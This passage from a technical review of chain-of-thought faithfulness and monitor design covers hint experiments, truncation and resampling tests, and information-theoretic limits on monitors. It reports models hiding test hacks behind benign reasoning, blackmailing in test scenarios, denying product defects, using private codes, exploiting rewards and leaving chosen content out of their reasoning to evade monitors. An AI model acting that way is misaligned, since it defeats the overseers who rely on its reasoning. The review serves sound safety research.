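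Studies of people who use attributions are older, and their results are mostly discouraging. Kumar and colleagues review several. In a 2020 study, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's results but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. A 2019 experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct. In a 2018 experiment with simple, transparent models, people who could see how a model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In another 2018 study, researchers observed a company's data science team and saw managers accept a model as useful because the features ranked most important matched their intuitions. An admissions office that expects its model to ignore race could accept an interventional score of zero just as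 readily, even though the two groups' admission rates differ by 40 percentage points.

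## Hints that change a model's answer without being mentioned

Language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text reads like an account of what led to the answer, and overseers would like to use it as one. The most common test of whether they can is the hint experiment:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
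3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Researchers call reasoning "unfaithful" if the hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. The third step is meant to show that the answer depends on the hint, and the fourth checks whether the reasoning reports this.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

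Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they attributed an answer to an expert or arranged example questions so that the correct answers formed a pattern. Models followed these cues without mentioning them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

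Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found that they mentioned the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to mention a hint presented as their own earlier answer (35.5%). The rates also depend on the classifier used to judge the text. In another study, Young ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

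Whether the overseer sees the reasoning or only the final answer also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search of 10,506 cases found that 55.4% mentioned the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, and 11.8% mentioned it in neither. The search is a generous measure of acknowledgment because it also counts mentions that dismiss the hint.

More recent experiments test influences that could arise in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark, such as that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. The models switched their choices in 31% to 53% of cases. A second language model, which was given the remark to look for, monitored the reasoning and detected the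 influence in 16% of the switches. When the user ordered the model to act on the remark and hide that it had done so, the monitor detected 62%, because the order itself tended to appear in the reasoning.

The share of switches the monitor caught depended heavily on the task. For hard exam questions where the example answers were all in the same position, it caught 5% of switches in six of the models and 75% in the seventh, Grok 3 Mini. When a remark changed which software library a model chose for a coding task, the monitor caught 93% of the switches.

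Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 downloadable models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cues revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as a batch of emails. They checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue. Every model recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, with drops of 8 to 77 percentage points, and also when it had to infer the preference from raw material. These drops matter for agents, which get much of their information from tools.

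### Separating a hint's effect from chance

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a switch between two runs may have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose a model picks B in 30% of runs without a hint and in 50% with one. The average causal effect of the hint is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If a researcher runs each version once, the chance of a switch to B is:

With the hint: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
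Asking twice without it: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

Chance alone would therefore produce three fifths as many switches as the experiment finds.

Two runs with different random draws also can't establish counterfactual dependence in a single case. If the hint never turns an answer away from B, 20 of every 50 B answers with the hint depend on it, and the other 30 would have been B anyway. If the model's reasoning omits the hint in one of those 30 runs, it leaves out nothing that changed the answer, but the experiment still scores it as unfaithful.

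Repeated sampling solves part of the problem. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

√[ 0.3 × 0.7/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n ]

With 10 runs with the hint and 10 without, the standard error of the measured effect is 21 percentage points, so the researcher could not tell an effect of 20 points from zero. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is 6.8 points, and a measured effect of 20 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33 points.

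In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked a version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 points. This is much more reliable than comparing one run with the hint to one without, but a hint with no effect would still pass the 10-point threshold about one time in twenty if the model picked the hinted answer 30% of the time without the hint. Even a precise estimate of a hint's average effect doesn't show which individual answers depended on it.

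The influence of a hint towards the correct option is easy to overestimate. A model that got a question wrong once may get it right on a second attempt without any help, so chance switches tend to land on the option the hint favours.

### How an unmentioned hint reaches the answer

A hint could change a model's answer directly or by changing its reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets the 2023 experiment as a rejection of the simplest causal graph, question → reasoning → answer. The hint changed the answers though no reasoning mentioned it, which comes close to holding the reasoning constant. But two pieces of reasoning can both omit a hint and still differ in ways that affect the answer.

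Macar and colleagues tested whether a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For each of their 40 questions, they took one piece of reasoning that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers rose as they pasted more, usually gradually. At least part of the hint's effect therefore passes through the reasoning, as a path-specific effect. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". One sign of it is that the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

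They found a similar effect when a model decided whether to interview a job candidate and only the candidate's name changed. The name affected which considerations the model wrote about, and those affected the decision. An overseer reading the reasoning for a single decision would see only ordinary remarks about the résumé.

### Truncating and editing the reasoning

Faithfulness can also mean that the answer depends on the reasoning. Testing this requires changing the reasoning text itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

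*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the result of cutting the reasoning just before step i:

log P(answer | question, all steps) − log P(answer | question, steps before i)

If the full reasoning makes the answer 95% likely and the first two steps alone make it 90% likely, the remaining steps score 0.05, using natural logarithms. If the first two steps make it only 25% likely, the remaining steps score 1.3.

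Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model write the rest again. On all eight tasks, this test showed more dependence on the reasoning than truncation did. In two further tests, replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering without reasoning, while rewording it preserved the accuracy. The benefit of reasoning therefore came from its content, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording.

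Truncation can miss an important step because the model has to answer before it can act on that step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model counting the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. The model starts towards the wrong answer, 20, by allowing four binary digits for each of the five sixes. In the thirteenth sentence, it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and it eventually reaches the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer straight after that sentence gives an accuracy of zero, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. When the researchers instead let the model continue from each sentence 100 times, accuracy rose sharply at the thirteenth.

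The choice of method also changed which sentences looked most important across 20 pieces of mathematical reasoning. Calculations ranked highest with forced answers, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more under resampling, since many calculations merely carried out a plan already in place.

Tests that edit a model's reasoning can also mislead. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model, and let the agent continue. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but only 20% of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is theatre. However, later steps often corrected the contradiction, and in those runs the reasoning written after the edit may have kept the answer the same. The audit also covered only 30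 pieces of reasoning.

Inserted text can also be a weak intervention when the model didn't write it itself. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences that expressed doubts or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced itself during resampling had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail.

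Removing the reasoning and substituting different reasoning can also give opposite results, because removal tests whether the text is necessary for the answer, while substitution tests whether different text is sufficient to change it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, where reasoning adds least to accuracy, substituting incorrect reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. The models followed the substituted reasoning even though they didn't need reasoning for that task.

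### Later steps held fixed or regenerated

Whoever changes a step must also decide what happens to the steps after it. Suppose a model works out the price of three tickets at $4 each. Its first step is "3 × 4 = 12", its second is "So the total is 12", and it can read the answer off either step. Here is what each change does to the answer:

| Change | Rest of the reasoning kept | Rest regenerated |
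|---|---|---|
| Delete the first step | 12, read from the second step | 12, if the model redoes the sum |
| Change the first step to "3 × 4 = 13" | 12, if the model reads the second step | 13 if the model copies the mistake, 12 if it notices |
| Delete the second step | 12, read from the first step | 12, because the model restates the total |
| Delete both steps | A guess | 12, if the model redoes the sum |

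Changing one reasoning step while keeping the later ones measures the step's direct effect on the answer. Regenerating the later ones measures the step's total effect, which includes its influence through what the model writes afterwards. Bogdan and colleagues estimated both kinds of effect between pairs of sentences. For direct effects, they blocked the model's access to one sentence and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. For total effects, they used resampling. The two estimates were weakly correlated, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

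Deleting either of the two steps while keeping the rest changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence, but deleting both leaves the model guessing. This is the same overdetermination as in the "or" system with both inputs on. Shapley values would divide the credit equally between the two steps, but they are impractical to compute for reasoning with hundreds of steps. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fully handle steps that are each sufficient on their own.

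Regeneration creates a related problem, since the model may write the deleted content again. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until a sentence's content no longer appeared later in the text, and counted how many attempts this took. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the four models blackmailed anyone. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects. So reasoning can mislead an overseer in the opposite way to an unmentioned hint, by including a motive that made almost no difference.

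### Steps that change the probable answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, leave the text as the model wrote it and ask how much each step changes the probability of the eventual answer. They borrow the term "advantage" from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, a remark about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. An earlier remark about checking the problem's set-up sounded just as important but had an advantage of zero.

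The researchers estimate each probability from 50 continuations, so the estimates again contain sampling noise. Near a probability of one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Testing each of 300 steps separately at the usual 5% level would also produce about 15 false alarms. The researchers instead look for points where the probability changes and stays changed, and call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 points.

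They applied this method to 100 stories in which most readers judged the author to be in the wrong. Adding a cue that suggested the opposite verdict raised a small Qwen model's agreement with that verdict from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. With the cue, the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began, so no step could change it much, including any that mentioned the cue.

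This seems to contradict the finding that hints work through the reasoning, but the studies used different models, hints and interventions. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt while they measured each reasoning step, whereas Macar and colleagues removed it first. If the hint and the reasoning it prompted would each be enough to produce the answer, the reasoning appears to affect the answer only once the hint is removed.

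A step can also be logically necessary but have no advantage. If a model always evaluates a Boolean expression correctly, the step that evaluates one part of it doesn't raise the probability of the right answer, because the model was going to do that part anyway. Yet a different result at that step might have led to a wrong answer. Du and colleagues accept this consequence on the grounds that advantage measures what a step adds beyond what one could already expect of the model.

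Other work applies the same idea to whole stretches of reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds that models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. The later steps do not change the answer's probability, and stopping once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. *Monitorability is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to make its reasoning more informative about its output also makes consequential reasoning more common.

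### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Some researchers conclude from the hint experiments that reasoning text is an unreliable account of what caused a model's answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) criticizes the widespread practice of treating it as an explanation. The paper estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among those on medical AI, the share was 38%.

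Researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 that the hints in these experiments were too easy to use. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the suggestion is weak evidence about harder tasks. If a model can complete a task only by working through it in text, the text has to contain that work. In one of DeepMind's tests, acting on the hint required several steps of arithmetic, and the hint no longer influenced answers without being acknowledged. METR (2025) summarises the DeepMind result as showing that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

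Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this argument further. They replaced a direct remark about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt: one company operates the airline, that company hires a contractor, and the contractor was fined for withholding pay. They checked that models could connect the airline to the fine when allowed to reason and mostly could not otherwise. The monitor's detection rate on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini.

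The direction of the result supports METR's position, but the monitor still missed about half of the switches. Some of those switches may have happened by chance, although the researchers had screened for choices that were stable without the remark. The monitor also saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, so it may have missed influences that the full text revealed.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava dispute how the hint test is scored. They regard an unmentioned hint as a sign of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, because a model's computation is spread over a great many numbers and any short account of it must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that a model is far more likely to mention a hint at least once if it reasons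 about the question several times. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of mentioning the hint, ten attempts would include at least one mention 94% of the time. An overseer could rerun a prompt to discover influences this way, but a mention in one run doesn't establish what caused the answer in another.

An incomplete explanation can be as harmful to an overseer as an unfaithful one if it omits the influence that matters. METR's argument protects least against influences that a model can use without reasoning step by step, such as a candidate's name or a user's stated opinion. This category may also grow, since Duzan and Cooper Stickland needed chains of six facts to make reasoning necessary for most models, but chains of fifteen for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

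## Reasoning text as evidence for a monitor

A monitor reads a model's reasoning to predict something about its output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The reasoning can be good evidence about the output without affecting it. Suppose a coding model always hard-codes the expected answers when a task comes with only two tests, and its reasoning always describes this plan. Replacing the reasoning would leave the code unchanged, so the reasoning would fail the causal tests of the previous section, but a monitor that read it would catch every case. If the model worked out its code in a shorthand the monitor couldn't read, the reasoning would have a large effect on the code but be useless to the monitor.

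A monitor therefore needs predictability, which mutual information measures. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out how much information a monitor needs and what can stop it from using that information. They also use mutual information as a training reward, which raises other problems.

### A limit on what a monitor can gain

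In their model, X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning, O is the output and Y is the property to monitor. The prompt affects the reasoning, both affect the output, and Y depends only on the prompt and output. The analysis therefore covers questions like "does this program hack its tests?" but may not cover questions about the model itself, such as whether it suspected it was being tested.

The researchers compare two ideal monitors, which both know the model's exact probabilities. One reads the prompt and the reasoning, and the other reads only the prompt. The difference in their accuracy, δ, is the gain from reading the reasoning, and it obeys

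0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

with the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof starts from a single prompt. Reading the reasoning changes the monitor's probabilities for Y, and its accuracy can't rise by more than the total size of those changes. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this total is at most the square root of twice the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old ones. Averaged over all prompts and all reasoning, the relative entropy is I(Y;Z|X).

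If the reasoning carries 0.005 nats of information about hacking, for example, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, so even an ideal monitor can gain at most 10 percentage points by reading the reasoning.

The bound is loose. Suppose half of all programs are hacks, the prompt gives no clue which, and the reasoning points to the right verdict 70% of the time. Reading the reasoning raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 points. The reasoning carries 0.119 bits (0.082 nats), so the bound allows a gain of 41 points. A bound half as large, √(I/2), also holds, because probabilities sum to 1 and so none can rise by more than half of the total change. It gives 20 points, almost exactly the true gain.

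High accuracy takes disproportionately more information. In the same setting, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% requires 0.53 bits and 99% requires 0.92 bits.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects rare misbehaviour. If one program in a hundred is a hack, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, so even perfectly informative reasoning can raise accuracy by only one percentage point. More useful measures are recall, which is the share of hacks the monitor catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other programs it flags.

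### Information about the wrong thing

Designers of a monitor often can't list in advance every property that will matter. They might hope that reasoning which is informative about the output as a whole, with a high I(O;Z|X), will also be informative about whichever property turns out to be important. The relation between the two quantities is

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

The last term is the information the reasoning adds about the output for someone who already knows Y. Neither term on the right can be negative, so if I(O;Z|X) is zero, the reasoning carries no information about any property of the output, and no monitor can gain from reading it.

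High mutual information between the reasoning and the output isn't sufficient for a monitor to detect hacking, because all of that information may be about other features of the output. For example, a model might write half of its programs with loops and half with recursion, and hack half the time regardless of which it uses. If its reasoning always includes the choice between loops and recursion and nothing else, it carries one bit of information about the output and none about hacking.

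This limits METR's argument that reasoning is trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. Anwar and colleagues agree that such reasoning must carry information about the output, but it may not carry information about the property the overseer is worried about.

### Opposite meanings with the same information

Even information about the right property can mislead. In their October 2026 paper, *Monitorability is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues sort a coding model's runs by whether the reasoning describes a hack and whether the code is one. Here are three ways the runs could divide, along with the accuracy of a literal-minded monitor, which expects a hack exactly when the reasoning describes one:

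| | Matching | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a hack, then hacks | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Describes a hack, then solves the task | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Looks benign, then hacks | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Looks benign, then solves the task | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of a literal-minded monitor | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy of an ideal monitor | 100% | 50% | 100% |

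In the reversed case, benign-looking reasoning always precedes a hack and talk of hacking always precedes honest code. An ideal monitor would invert its verdict. A monitor that took the words at face value would be wrong every time, which is worse than guessing at random. Mutual information is the same in both cases because it depends only on how reliably one variable goes with the other, regardless of what the words mean.

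A model that hides a hack behind benign reasoning on every run has zero mutual information in this table because its output never varies. A model that never hacks also has zero, so an overseer who saw only that figure could not tell the two apart.

### Information gap and elicitation error

An ideal monitor in effect considers every output that could follow the reasoning, judges each one, and averages the verdicts:

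P(y|x,z) = Σ π(o|x,z) g(y|x,o)

Here π is the model's true probability of each output, g is the correct verdict on it, and the sum runs over outputs. A real monitor has only its own expectation of what the model will produce, q, and its own judgement of each output, v. Anwar and colleagues prove that its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap is the average relative entropy between π and q, and the elicitation error is the average relative entropy between g and v. Suppose the reasoning contains the phrase "return the expected values", and the model then writes a list of memorised answers. A monitor that predicts an ordinary calculation from this phrase has an information gap. A monitor that predicts the list but doesn't classify it as cheating has an elicitation error. The literal-minded monitor's failure in the reversed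 case is entirely an information gap.

The information gap and the elicitation error have different remedies. Training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs narrows the information gap, and using a copy of the model as the monitor closes it, since q then equals π. This explains an earlier finding that a model trained to reason in code was its own best monitor. But using a copy does not reduce the elicitation error, and a copy of a model that cheats may not judge cheating reliably. Greater capacity or more computing time can reduce the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to dominate for current models because they are still poor at reasoning in code. Known failures include monitors that accept a plausible excuse and monitors that follow instructions planted in the text they read.

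A real monitor may also do better with only the reasoning than with the output, because a sentence about hard-coding the answers is much easier to judge than two hundred lines of code. This can't happen with an ideal monitor, because once the prompt and output are known, the reasoning adds no information about Y.

For the same reason, I(Y;Z|X) can understate how useful reasoning is. In the opening example, the prompt alone determines whether the model will hack, so I(Y;Z|X) is zero. Although an ideal monitor could predict the hack from the prompt, a real monitor can't simulate the model and learns a great deal from a sentence stating the plan. Anwar and colleagues point to an alternative measure, usable information, which counts only what a given class of monitors can extract. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can increase when a model writes out what was already implicit.

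When I(O;Z|X) is positive, the reasoning affects the output. An ordinary language model computes its output from the prompt and the reasoning, with fresh random draws, so once the prompt is fixed, no common cause can link the reasoning and the output. Swapping in reasoning from another run would change the probabilities of some outputs. But the measure doesn't show which part of the reasoning has the effect. An early remark may determine the output, and the sentence that alerts the monitor may come later and have no effect on it.

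### Mutual information as a training reward

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring a model's reasoning as a safety method but warned that the method may be fragile, because development decisions can weaken it. Anwar and colleagues respond that developers can also train a model to be easier to monitor. They use an estimate of the conditional mutual information I(O;Z|X) as the training reward.

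For each prompt, the model produces a group of K traces (a trace is the reasoning from one run), each followed by an output. The researchers then compute how probable every output would have been after every trace in the group. The score for run i is

log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log [ (1/K) Σ π(o_i | x, z_k) ]

where the sum runs over all K traces. They divide the score by the length of the output so that long outputs don't earn more.

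In a group of four traces, for example, an output might have probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the score before the adjustment for length is ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98 nats. If the output were equally probable after all four traces, the score would be zero. A trace therefore scores well when it makes its own output more predictable than other traces for the same prompt do.

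Calculating the score requires no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor misses. In the first paper, Anwar and colleagues added the score to the usual reward while training models on coding, mathematics and translating theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On coding and mathematics, the monitor was about as accurate as when training directly rewarded reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict, a method that requires labels. On the Lean task, the benefit was smaller and some hacking remained.

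The October paper uses the score in a separate stage after the usual training and makes two changes. The first is to focus on the least informative traces. The average score can rise because clear traces become clearer while opaque ones stay the same. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the scores within each group at the 75th percentile, so a trace gets no extra credit for scoring above it.

The second change penalizes the model for altering which outputs follow a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could earn a high score by attaching new private meanings to its words. The researchers also use the information reward to train only how the model writes its reasoning, and the penalty to train only how it writes its output. They want the model to write different reasoning but still interpret it as before.

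The penalty doesn't hold the model's rate of misbehavior constant. A model that conceals hacks can improve its score by describing them openly, which the paper calls revelation, or by switching to honest reasoning that leads to honest code, which it calls replacement. The reward doesn't inherently favor either. A penalty on changes in the overall frequency of each output would have discouraged replacement, but it would have let the model change what its words mean.

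### Results on coding tasks

The main test used a 7-billion-parameter model that frequently hacked simple programming tasks and concealed the hacks in its reasoning. A program counted as a hack if it passed the tests the model could see but failed tests the model couldn't see. The table shows the starting model, the full method and three variations. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

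| Training | Hacks | Correct programs | Recall on hacks | False alarms | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| Reward for length only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |
| No focus on the least informative traces | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 182 |
| No penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |

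The monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with a standard error of about 7 points across five training runs, and false alarms hardly increased. The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Undetected hacks fell from about 851 to about 167 per thousand programs, mostly because there was less hacking. They would have fallen to about 262 even if recall had stayed at 1.4%.

Longer reasoning gives a monitor more to read, so the researchers trained a comparison model with a reward for length alone. At nearly the same average length, its recall was only 3.9%. When they trained such a model for longer, it padded its reasoning by copying out the program.

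The penalty and the focus on the least informative traces together kept false alarms fairly rare and increased the share of correct programs, but each lowered recall. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more than half of the hacks but also flagged a fifth of all other programs, and only 20.7% of programs were correct. Removing the focus on the least informative traces also raised recall, but it led to more false alarms and fewer correct programs.

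In an intervention, the researchers gave the trained model's reasoning to the starting model and let it write the code. The starting model produced correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning and 48.2% when the trained model wrote the code. The starting model could already turn good reasoning into good code, so the improvement came mainly from changing the reasoning the model wrote, which is replacement. The remaining hacks were also easier to detect, which fits revelation.

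The reasoning's influence on the code, measured by truncation, also rose about sixfold. The share of traces whose stated plan matched the program rose from 7% to 79%. Among the trained models' remaining hacks in this analysis, the monitor caught 65 of 88 when the reasoning matched the program and 6 of 56 when it didn't.

A second test used a customer-support model that denied known product defects. After training, denials fell from 55.6% of the relevant conversations to 24.5%, and the monitor's recall on them rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Without the penalty, the denials disappeared.

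### Better evidence without more influence

The researchers also trained a model on three standard sets of harmful requests: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. A monitor read the beginning of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. The researchers scored the monitor by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe responses and on unsafe ones, so that it couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict.

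With one Qwen-based monitor, balanced accuracy rose after training from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench and by about 5 points on each of the other two benchmarks. The reasoning became slightly shorter, and a reward for length made the predictions worse. But truncating the reasoning changed the chance of an unsafe response no more than it had before training. The reasoning had become better evidence of the response, with no measured increase in its effect on the response. Someone using truncation to decide whether this reasoning was worth monitoring would have missed the improvement.

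Much of the improvement on HarmBench came from the model writing fewer misleading plans. Before training, it often wrote early on that it would comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe response. Such plans appeared in 68.8% of the openings that preceded safe responses before training, and in 23.6% after. False alarms fell from 54.1% to 24.0%. The change was only 5 to 7 points on the other two sets.

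### Copied answers

The most obvious way to make an output predictable is to write it out in the reasoning first. A copy gives no new information to a monitor that can already see the output. After training, 34.7% of the coding traces contained copies, but deleting them reduced recall only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

The reward also gives the model little reason to copy the answer. On a set of science questions, the researchers replaced the trained model's reasoning with the bare answer, and the score rose by less than 3% because the original reasoning already made the answer nearly as predictable. Reasoning with the answer added at the end scored higher than the answer alone. When the researchers put the right answer after reasoning about a different question, the score became negative.

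Those tests involved models that had no reason to know how the reward worked. In the first paper, Anwar and colleagues told a model during training that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers consider the effect on the estimate too small to matter. Still, the estimate was 26% higher than with the ordinary prompt, while the judge's rating of the reasoning's completeness fell slightly, from 3.81 to 3.52 out of 4. A more capable model might work out how the reward works without being told.

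### Private codes

Because the score uses the model's own probabilities, reasoning that only the model understands can score as well as plain English. The researchers tested this with simple equations, in a setting where unreadable reasoning would have earned the highest reward. In one of five runs with a small model, the model stopped concealing its reasoning and wrote out its steps clearly. In three others, it left out some steps or included mistakes that it then ignored. In the fifth, it produced text that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information, although the model could no longer solve the equations.

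Computing the probabilities with a different model, such as the monitor, would remove the reward for private codes, but Anwar and colleagues expect this to make estimation and training harder. The October paper's penalty instead discourages new codes. It doesn't protect against old ones, because it preserves the meanings the model's words had at the start of training. If the starting model already followed an innocent phrase with a hack, the penalty would preserve that link, and training could only make the phrase rarer.

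### Errors in the estimate

The estimate is on average too low, and it can't exceed log K, which is 4 bits for the groups of 16 in the first paper. That would be more than enough for a yes-or-no property, but whole programs can differ in far more ways. Once a trace distinguishes its output from those of the other 15 runs, further detail doesn't increase the reward. Larger groups raise this limit, but a group of K runs requires K² probabilities, so doubling the group size quadruples the computation. Agents that take many steps would require an especially large amount of computation.

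The error can also change as training makes the model's behaviour more uniform, so the estimate may rise even when the true information does not.

### A measure that becomes a target

Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds text to the reasoning, and I(O;Z|X) rises, then no property of the output becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict, and at least one becomes easier. But training can also remove text. A model could delete one bit about whether it is hacking and add two bits about its choice of loops and variable names. The reward would go up even though the monitor had lost the information it needed to detect hacking.

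The researchers also tracked how the estimate and the monitor's accuracy changed during training. When the estimate wasn't part of the reward and the models learned to conceal hacks, the two fell together, with an average correlation of 0.84 on coding and 0.48 on mathematics. When the estimate was part of the reward, the correlations were 0.19 and −0.12. The researchers consider this a success because the monitor stayed accurate, which left little variation in accuracy to correlate with the estimate. But a developer who trains on the estimate can no longer use it to judge how well the monitor is working. On the Lean task, the correlation was weak whether or not the estimate was part of the reward. Developers who use this method need separate tests with known misbehaviour, like the hidden tests in the coding experiment.

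### Current models

All of these methods depend on the model putting its reasoning into text, and the newest models need to do so less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

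凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that take those students up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

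OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without visible reasoning. Some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects monitoring through reasoning to become harder as models improve.

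The two abilities affect different terms in the equation for I(O;Z|X). When a model can solve a problem without text, the prompt may largely determine the output, so the reasoning adds little information. When a model can leave out chosen content, its reasoning may remain informative about most of the output but omit the one property relevant to the monitor. Astra shows signs of this second problem. OpenAI's documentation, which *astra is hard to monitor* quotes, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

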